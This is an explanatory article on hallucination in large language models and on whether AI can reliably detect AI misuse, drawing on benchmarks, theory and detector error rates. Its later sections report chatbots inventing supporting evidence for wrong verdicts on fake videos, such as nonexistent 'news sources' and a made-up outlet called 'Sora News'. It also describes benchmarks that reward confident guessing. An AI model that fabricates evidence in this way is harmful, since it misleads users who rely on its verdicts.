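# Hallucination in Large Language Models and the Use of AI to Detect AI Misuse

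## What hallucination is and how a misuse detector is scored

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that has no support in the model's input or in any source. The term is mostly used for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to produce new text. Psychologists use the same word for seeing or hearing things that are not there, but the two are only loosely alike, because a language model that gives a wrong date has not perceived anything.

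AI systems, including language models, are now also used to detect AI-enabled misuse, meaning harmful or deceptive acts that people carry out with AI, such as faked footage, undeclared AI writing or help with weapons. A detector is any system that classifies items by whether they are AI-generated, harmful or abusive. Universities run detectors on student essays, fact-checkers on videos, and AI companies on the requests people send to chatbots. It is somewhat odd to use a technology with a reputation for making things up to decide whether other material is fake. How much this matters depends on what the detector outputs and how often it is wrong.

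### An invented fact and an invented source

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of an invented fact in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Even without knowing his birthday, a reader could tell that at least two were wrong because the dates differ.

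The same researchers, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, then asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. Meta's Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three sound like dissertations in Kalai's field, but none has the right title or year, and anyone who cited one would be citing a document that does not exist.

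A real source with invented contents is harder to catch than an invented source, because the reader has to check what the source says as well as whether it exists. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) shows a model citing the paper behind SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, for the claim that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

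Surveys also classify hallucinations by how they relate to the source document. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the document and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds something the document does not contain, which may be true. In its example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the source text never mentioned. Such an addition is harmless in a summary of a novel, but it is serious in a report on what a suspect wrote to a chatbot, even if it is true.

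Many AI errors involve no invention. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November 2026, tested 18 models on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same task, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A confidently stated miscount of mugs technically fits the definition of hallucination, but the model made it by misreading the picture. A useful test is whether a system that could not write any words could have made the same mistake, as it could with the mugs but not with a made-up dissertation.

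### Why models state falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the sort of text that people write. A model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday this way. When a sentence calls for a birthday that the training text never supplied, a date is still the most plausible continuation, and one date is as plausible as another.

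Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads a language model to make errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their theorem relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in telling valid statements from invalid ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The reasoning draws on an old statistical method that uses the share of facts that appeared only once to estimate the share that never appeared.

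Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's journal on misinformation, that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a different cause. Their analysis covers any system fitted to the distribution of human language, however it produces its words. They point out that a system that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would be useless. The example shows that a false answer requires both a gap in what the model has learned and a push to answer anyway.

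The pressure to guess comes largely from tests. After the first stage of training, developers refine the model and judge progress by benchmarks, many of which give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. This rewards guessing, as does a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A blind guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so it earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know", and developers who optimise for the score will end up with the model that guesses.

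If each wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. That is positive only when *p* is above one half, so declining to answer scores better when *p* is below one half. Kalai and colleagues want the field's main benchmarks to adopt this kind of scoring because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

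### How often current models hallucinate

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. Its 3,000 questions cover areas such as law, health, business and software, and models answer from what they learned in training, without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. When the benchmark first appeared, in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

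The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of all questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of the remaining 21, or roughly 57%. The same result can be accurately described as a wrong answer to about one in eight of all questions, or to more than half of those the model did not get right.

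Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. Judging by its name, it is a tiny model by current standards, and it presumably achieves this rate by often declining to answer. A low rate on this measure is evidence of restraint but is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

The opposite case appeared in September 2026, on the earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy then on record, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The newer model attempted more questions, and its additional right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. Its hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy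 was four points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% early in the afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m., according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), and OpenAI kept changing it afterwards. The company told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. The 2% and 51% figures differ because they come from different tests, not because of these corrections. One of the tests counts only the questions that the model failed to get right, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

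Models with web access hallucinate less, but they still do so often. *HalluHard* consists of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, each followed by further questions from a second model that plays the user. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Those figures date from February 2026, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since, so they are a poor guide to current rates. The more useful finding is that search helps a model find a real source, but the model may still misstate what the source contains.

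Thousands of such claims are too many to check by hand, so Fan and colleagues used a language model. Their system extracts each claim, searches for the cited work, fetches its full text, and checks whether the work exists and whether it supports the claim. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had also checked, the system matched the students' agreed verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was sound and 87.9% of the time on whether the content was. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. The sample was small, covering ten responses in one subject. Still, one of the field's tests for hallucination relies on a language model to check claims, and the model does not do much worse than a second human.

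### Three designs of detector

People often mean different tools by "AI detection". The simplest to use is the chatbot verdict, a written judgement that a general-purpose language model gives when asked. For example, a person uploads a video of an explosion and asks whether it is real. The model might reply that the footage is authentic, that the smoke drifts consistently with the wind, and that a news agency verified the clip last spring. The verdict may be wrong, the rationale (the reasons the model writes for its verdict) may misdescribe how the smoke moves, and the summary of the evidence may refer to a news report that nobody wrote. A rationale can also be true and still have played no part in producing the verdict.

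A language-model judge is a language model given a written policy and asked to rule on whether content breaks it. An AI company might supply a rule against instructions for making explosives, along with a conversation, and ask for one of three labels. Alansari and Luqman note that hallucination is less frequent in tasks where a model picks from a fixed set of options than in tasks where it writes freely. The judge can still choose the wrong label, but software that accepts only the permitted labels prevents it from returning an invented one. If the judge also writes a rationale, it may quote a sentence that the user never typed or rely on a clause that is not in the policy.

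The evidence can be wrong before it reaches the judge. Shao's list of real incidents includes Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, fabricating content in transcripts of medical conversations. A judge given such a transcript could reason flawlessly and still be ruling on words that nobody spoke.

A trained classifier is a model that developers train for one detection task, usually on many examples with known answers. It returns a score or a label, such as 0.93 for an essay, and no prose. Developers sometimes build classifiers out of language models, so a classifier may work internally much as a chatbot does. Like spam filters and medical tests, it can misclassify. If it gives 0.93 to an essay that a student wrote alone, the error is as bad for the student as a chatbot's false accusation. But the classifier cannot make up a source to support its score. Invented evidence can appear only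 if a person or a chatbot later writes an explanation of the score.

It is unclear whether the lack of a written explanation is an advantage. A fluent but false explanation may persuade a reviewer where a bare number would not. Shao suggests that the fluency and authoritative tone of AI text invite trust, but calls this effect speculative and says it needs testing. But an explanation also gives the reviewer something to check, which a score of 0.93 does not. If a judge quotes a threatening sentence that is not in the conversation, the reviewer can spot the mistake within seconds.

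### Counting the errors

The same measures apply to all three designs. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that a detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of guilty items that it misses, and the detection rate is the share that it catches. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are guilty. Precision is the share of flagged items that are guilty, and it matters most to a person reviewing a flag.

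A detector that returns a score needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an item. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 means that fewer harmless items are flagged but more misuse is missed. Lowering it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses among a range of error rates for the same detector. Some detectors can also abstain by reporting that they cannot classify an item. A fair test has to report how often they do this, since a detector can avoid most mistakes by abstaining on every difficult item.

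People tend to confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. The two can be very far apart. The formula that connects them is:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are misuse and 999,000 are legitimate. A detector that catches 95% of misuse flags 950 of the misuse messages and misses 50. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 legitimate messages. Of its 10,940 flags, 950 are correct, a precision of about 9%. A detector that catches the same share of misuse but has a false positive rate of 0.05% flags only about 500 legitimate messages, and its precision is about 66%.

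The first two rows of the table repeat these cases. The other two keep the detector with the 1% false positive rate and change only the material it examines.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | about 66% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | about 91% |
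| 1 in 2 | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | about 99% |

The last row matters because developers often test a detector on a set that is half misuse and half legitimate use. Nearly every flag is right on such a set, but more than nine in ten are wrong when the same detector is used where misuse is rare. Accuracy, the share of all rulings that are correct, is also a poor guide, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the million messages.

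A precision of 9% can be acceptable if a flag only sends a message to a human reviewer. The detector has cut a million messages down to about 11,000, and misuse is about 87 times as common among those as in the original million. If a flag closes an account or starts a disciplinary case with no further check, about ten innocent people face that action for each person rightly caught.

### The argument against using these models as detectors

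A common objection to using large language models to detect misuse is that they make things up and so cannot be relied on. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, comes close to this view, concluding that language models should not make safety-critical decisions on their own. That conclusion applies only to models that work without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control.

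Cossio argues that hallucination is inevitable, citing a mathematical result from earlier work. The proof starts with a list of everything a model would output and defines the "truth" to differ from that list, so any computable model errs on some set of questions. The proof is correct, but it applies equally to any computer program that gives answers, including a trained classifier that returns only yes or no. It also doesn't establish how often a model will err on real videos or essays, since the theorem is consistent with a detector being wrong once in ten million items or half the time.

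The objection therefore has to rest on measured error rates, and it assumes that error rates on recall tests carry over to detection, which needs checking. *AA-Omniscience* tests whether a model can recall obscure facts without reference material. A detector judges an item it has been given, which may be easier or harder. For a chatbot verdict or a language-model judge, the objection holds to the extent that invention changes the ruling or puts a false reason into a case file where no one checks it. The premise about making things up does not apply to a classifier that returns only a score. Such a classifier may still be too unreliable to use, but the evidence for that must be its false positive rate on the kind of innocent material it will encounter in use.

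## Whether a model that invents facts can still check them

People can recognise a true statement that they could not have produced themselves. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Mongolia may still pick Ulaanbaatar from a list of four cities. The objection that a hallucinating model makes an unreliable detector assumes that producing and recognising true statements are the same ability. Several research groups have measured whether the two abilities differ in language models as they do in people. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about pretraining also connects them, though it is easy to mistake the direction of the implication.

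### A theorem that connects writing and checking

The theorem rests on a yes-or-no problem that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". A classifier must label each plausible statement of some kind, such as a claim that a certain person was born on a certain date, as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes contains no mistakes, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors of the same kind.

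Any language model can act as this classifier without writing a word, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. For a model that receives no prompt, the result is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate in writing, the probability that a statement it generates is an error.
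- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the classifier built from the model gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each, so the ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|. Here A is the set of statements above the cut-off, p̂(A) is the probability that the model generates one of them, and p(A) is the probability that the training distribution supplies one.

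The last term measures how badly calibrated the model is. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if the two probabilities differed, the model could lower its training loss just by scaling its probabilities up or down. For a model that answers prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt *c* over the smallest number of erroneous ones, and the cut-off changes to match:

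err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c| − δ

The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. The classifier wrongly accepts any error above the cut-off. Each such error adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, since random errors make up half of the test. But the model generates each one with probability greater than 1/|E|, so the error adds at least twice as much to err.

Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. If these make up a share *q* of the training distribution, they add *q*/2 to err_iiv. The model must place nearly the same total probability below the cut-off, at least *q* − δ. Valid statements account for only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least *q* − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

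For a person whose birthday never appeared in training, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability puts each one below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the true date along with the 364 wrong ones, which makes err_iiv one half. Since δ is zero here, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

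So poor classification implies frequent errors in writing. The objection to AI detectors depends on the converse, that frequent errors in writing imply poor classification, which is false. Suppose instead that the model splits its probability evenly between the true date and one wrong date from a popular website. It then gives a false birthday half the time. But its classifier accepts the true date and rejects 363 of the 364 wrong ones, so it mislabels only about 0.14% of the test, and δ is still zero. The model is therefore excellent at checking randomly chosen dates but useless for checking its own output, because the one wrong date it produces is also the one it accepts.

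The theorem also concerns a probability compared with a cut-off, whereas a chatbot gives its verdict by writing a sentence. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining can leave a chatbot less well calibrated. Experiments are needed to show how well such models check facts when asked.

### Models recognise a fact before they can produce it

Nobody outside an AI company knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training text, which complicates experiments with real facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a substance named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then trained four families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama), each at two sizes, on ten paraphrases of every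 fact.

As training went on, the researchers asked each model to produce the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"), confirm it, and reject a corrupted version. A model's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it checks a given answer and how well it produces one.

All the models learned to check answers before they learned to produce them. For a stretch of training, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one well above chance but could almost never name it. With more training, production usually caught up, although the smaller Phi model kept a gap between the two abilities to the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching it would not see the gap open or close.

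The researchers next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in the larger models. This is close to a direct counterexample to the objection, because a model in this state answers a question wrongly but still judges other people's answers to it reasonably well.

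In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence so that each fact had a new answer, and continued training. Models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now false. Real text often omits this too. An article about a new minister may not mention that the previous one has left, so a chatbot could state the current minister's name correctly and also confirm a claim that names the predecessor.

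Not every study has found that checking is easier. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues that found no gap between producing and checking answers to a set of common factual questions, and work by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing than at judging. Davidson and colleagues attribute the first result to facts so common that both abilities had already levelled off, and the second to a different kind of task. Their own data fit the first explanation, but the second is more of a conjecture, and they leave open when and why the gap changes direction.

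### Checking in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Google, both of which have since released newer models. They could not control what these models had learned, so they chose real facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong versions were plausible, such as an index value off by up to 2%. The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

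| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

The first column is not directly comparable with the other two, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a closing share price. GPT 5.4 averages 73% at checking, 23 points better than guessing, and 45% at production, about 45 points better than guessing. The higher checking scores therefore don't show that checking is the stronger skill. Models that produce more right answers are also better checkers, but even the best of them accepts about one wrong answer in six. The smallest model, GPT 5.4 nano, declined to answer most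 of the harder production questions but did not do the same when checking, where it scored below chance.

Davidson and colleagues give a more practical example, in which Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game and Alice is right. For games of that period, GPT 5.4 gives the correct score half the time. If they ask it to check both of their answers, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time and neither 17.6% of the time. (These figures assume that its errors on the two answers are independent.) Checking is more useful here than asking for the score, mainly because the model rarely accepts only the wrong answer.

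Most of the models in the table also lean towards saying yes. GPT 5.4 accepts 82% of right answers but rejects only 64% of wrong ones. At medium reasoning effort, it accepted 90% of right answers but rejected only 61% of wrong ones. For GPT 5.4 mini, the rejection rate fell from 54% to 43%. Gemini's two larger models changed little. If the same lean carried over to misuse detection, the wording of the question would affect which errors a model makes. It would miss fakes when asked "Is this genuine?" and flag genuine items when asked "Is this fake?" Nobody tested that here, but it would be easy to test before using such a model.

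Asking a second company's model helps, but less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, because the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong NBA score in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For share prices, they both accepted the same wrong price in 3% of cases, 3.3 times the expected rate.

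### Better writers make errors that are harder to catch

The wrong answers in those tests came from the researchers. In practice, a detector faces errors and fakes from other AI systems, and these systems improve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the checker. Fifteen models, mostly open ones of various sizes plus GPT-4o, each solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged whether solutions from all 15 were correct, without seeing the right answer.

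Checkers were less likely to catch mistakes in solutions written by stronger models, though the writer's strength had little effect on whether they accepted correct work. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large open model, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the drop isn't simply due to stronger models failing only on harder problems.

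Zhou and colleagues looked at the solutions to find out why. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. When a strong model misses a case early on, it carries the mistake through consistently, and the result reads like a correct solution. A checker that relies on contradictions and obvious slips will therefore do worse as the models writing the solutions improve.

A bigger checker does not always help much. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but on the hardest mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o offered little advantage over a far smaller checker. Checkers often worked out their own solution first and compared it with the one they were given. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the correct solutions that they wrongly rejected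 involved a mistake in the checker's own working. In these cases, as the objection predicts, a model's errors in producing answers led to errors in checking them.

The result gives a reason to distrust a detection rate that a company measured on the output of an earlier generation of AI systems, although these models are all old and the result concerns mathematics problems rather than deepfakes.

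### Asking a model about its own inventions

Models that describe pictures can also be tested, because a caption can mention things that are not there. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and small model, describe 500 photographs. In one caption it invented a clock on the wall. When asked "Is there a clock in the image?", the same model correctly answered "No".

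The researchers asked this kind of question about every invented object in the 500 captions and deleted the object whenever the model answered "No". The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long description tends to follow common patterns in language, such as mentioning a clock in a living room, whereas the answer to a direct question depends more on the picture.

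The experiment is seriously flawed as a test of detection because the researchers asked only about objects they already knew were invented. A model that answered "No" to every question would have got a perfect score. Testing whether the method works on a new picture would also require asking about the real objects and measuring how often the model wrongly denied them, which is the false positive rate. Direct questions did help, but the figures imply that the model answered "No" for only a little over a third of its inventions and confirmed the rest.

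### Semantic entropy and errors that repeat

An older idea is to ask the model the same question several times and compare its answers, rather than ask it for a verdict. If a model is making up an answer, it may make up a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation. The paper appeared in *Nature* and became a standard reference for later work.

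The method starts by asking the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments), with some randomness in how the model picks its words. It then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as different answers. Two answers go in the same group if a language model or a smaller specialised program judges that each implies the other.

The last step computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are. In the simplest version, a group containing a share *p* of the answers contributes −*p* log₂ *p*, and these contributions add up to the entropy in bits. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit, and ten different meanings give about 3.3 bits. A system then flags answers whose entropy exceeds a threshold as likely inventions. In one of the paper's examples,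 a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

Farquhar and colleagues compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Asking the model to rate whether its own answer was true and computing entropy over exact wordings each scored about 0.70. The grouping step could cause false alarms. In one case, semantic entropy flagged a correct answer because some of the repeated answers gave a full date and others only the year.

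Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors. If a model learned a common misconception from its training text, it will repeat it every time, and the entropy will be close to zero. Alansari and Luqman make the same point about consistency checks in general. How much this limitation matters was unclear in 2024, but later work suggests that it matters a good deal.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and separated the errors that came out the same every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy, which measures variation between answers, scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36–0.54 on the consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. Much of this drop follows by definition, because the consistent errors were selected for having almost no variation. But the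 model's judgments of its own answers, which do not depend on variation, also scored lower on consistent errors (0.53–0.75) than on varying ones (0.67–0.85).

Tan and colleagues compared nine models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, a growing share of the mistakes in better models will be ones that repeated questioning cannot find.

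*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether repeated errors are harder to detect in themselves or only harder for detectors that look for disagreement between answers. It called repeated errors "Ghost" hallucinations and varying ones "Flickering". In one Ghost case, a model said three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. Detectors that used disagreement as the signal again performed at or near chance on Ghosts. Darshan and colleagues call this comparison of the two groups partly circular, because disagreement was also used to define them.

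They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other signals, such as how much the wording of the full responses varied. The gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. For two models with an unusual design that fills in text gradually, they could also use signals from a single answer. Ghosts then scored between 0.60 and 0.79, so they are harder to detect but still detectable. In a stricter check, which used one set of answers to sort the errors and another to score them, the gap held on two question sets and nearly vanished on the third. All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the share of errors that were Ghosts ranged from 16% to 77% depending on the model and the questions.

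Both studies found that repeated errors tend to be specific to one model. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, one of Darshan and colleagues' models answered *Bleak House* three times, while another gave three different wrong titles. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. Their detector was better at spotting consistent errors when it could read the internal activity of a second model as well as the first. These results are compatible with Davidson and colleagues' findings on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, because two models can share more errors than chance would predict and still disagree about most of them. A different company's model is therefore a better check than the same model asked again.

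### Facts, origin and intent

All of these experiments use statements that are either true or false, and a model could usually have learned which from its training text. Davidson and colleagues found that when the training text contains too little about a subject, such as lottery numbers from the early 2000s, models fail at checking facts as well as producing them. A video of an explosion that supposedly took place this morning is at least as hard to check, since no training text describes the event. The model would have to judge from the footage or search for reports.

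Detecting misuse also often requires knowing where something came from or what someone wants it for. A university needs to know who wrote an essay, and every fact in it can be correct whoever wrote it. An AI company needs to know whether a question about a poison comes from a worried parent or from someone planning a murder, and the two may type the same words. Kalai and colleagues leave a mild version of this problem out of their theorem, giving the example of a user who asks about phones and means land lines, while the model answers about mobile phones. Nobody can identify the mistake from the question and the answer alone.

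When misuse and innocent use produce identical items, a detector that is given only the item must score both the same. On such items its detection rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold, so its precision equals the base rate and a flag adds no information. A larger model, or one that never hallucinated, would do no better. Most real cases are less extreme, because AI-written essays differ on average from students' essays and a user's purpose may become clear after a few more messages. Each kind of misuse has to be tested to find out how much it differs from innocent use. Where the items don't differ, a detector needs outside evidence, such as earlier drafts of the essay or other requests from the same account.

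## Chatbots asked if a picture or video is real

People who see a startling video online can ask a chatbot whether it is real. Users of the social network X commonly ask Grok, the site's chatbot, "is this real?" Chatbots are the kind of detector most prone to hallucination.

### Twenty fake videos from Sora

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three chatbots on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Both authors work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a database of false claims. They used Sora to make 20 videos of claims from that database. Sora adds a visible watermark, a small logo that moves around the frame, so they used a free online tool to make a copy of each video without it. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about both versions of each video, which gave 40 prompts per chatbot for each version.

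| Chatbot | Failed without watermark | Failed with watermark | Disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% | 10% |

A chatbot failed if it called the video real, denied that AI had made it, or declined to answer. Chomnalez and Marchl counted refusals as failures because a user who gets one does not learn that the video is fake. That is a reasonable way to measure how much the chatbots help users, but it means the failure rates combine wrong answers with refusals, which do not mislead users.

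All 20 videos were fake, so the test could not measure how often chatbots mistake real videos for fake ones. A chatbot that answered "AI-generated" to every upload would have scored perfectly.

In addition to missing fakes, which is an ordinary false negative, the chatbots fabricated support for their wrong verdicts. When given a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the scene at the US-Mexico border and claimed that "news sources" confirmed it or were consistent with it. Grok was given a watermarked video of a false story about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran, and described it as a segment from "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. Grok had apparently taken the name from the watermark, which was the best evidence that the video was fake.

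The chatbots also rarely disclosed that they could not do the task. An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but did not explain why ChatGPT seldom tells users this. OpenAI could fix this by training ChatGPT to decline the question, which would not require any progress in detection. But NewsGuard's scoring would count every such refusal as a failure, so it rewards guessing, as do benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

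Google replied that it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI, which carries a hidden watermark called SynthID. After NewsGuard removed the visible marks from five images made with Google's image generator, Gemini correctly identified all five. xAI, which makes Grok, did not reply.

### Full Fact's 39 errors

In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published results from a longer trial that used claims already circulating online. Since February, its reporters had written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. They asked again afterwards to see if the article had changed the answers. In the first five months they found 39 major errors.

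Each of the 39 is a list entry that can cover several chatbots. Thirty-three date from before the articles came out. In 14 of those, at least one chatbot accepted a fake or edited picture or video as real. For example, four models said that an AI-generated image of the Earth as seen from the Artemis II space mission was real. In another ten, a chatbot attached genuine footage to the wrong event, place or date. Grok and ChatGPT both said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also named the street and said that an Israeli outlet had first posted the footage on 26 October 2024.

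Only one entry is a clear false positive, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. This doesn't show that false positives are rare, because fact-checkers mostly look at things they suspect are false.

The chatbots made the six remaining errors after Full Fact had published its fact checks. In five of them, a chatbot repeated a mistake that Full Fact had corrected, including Gemini's answer about the market fire. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor. Other corrections worked, and every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window changed its answer once the fact check was online.

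OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its API, which connects software to a model, and so had not tested ChatGPT as consumers use it. It also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is serious because a model that could not open a link would have answered without seeing the image or video.

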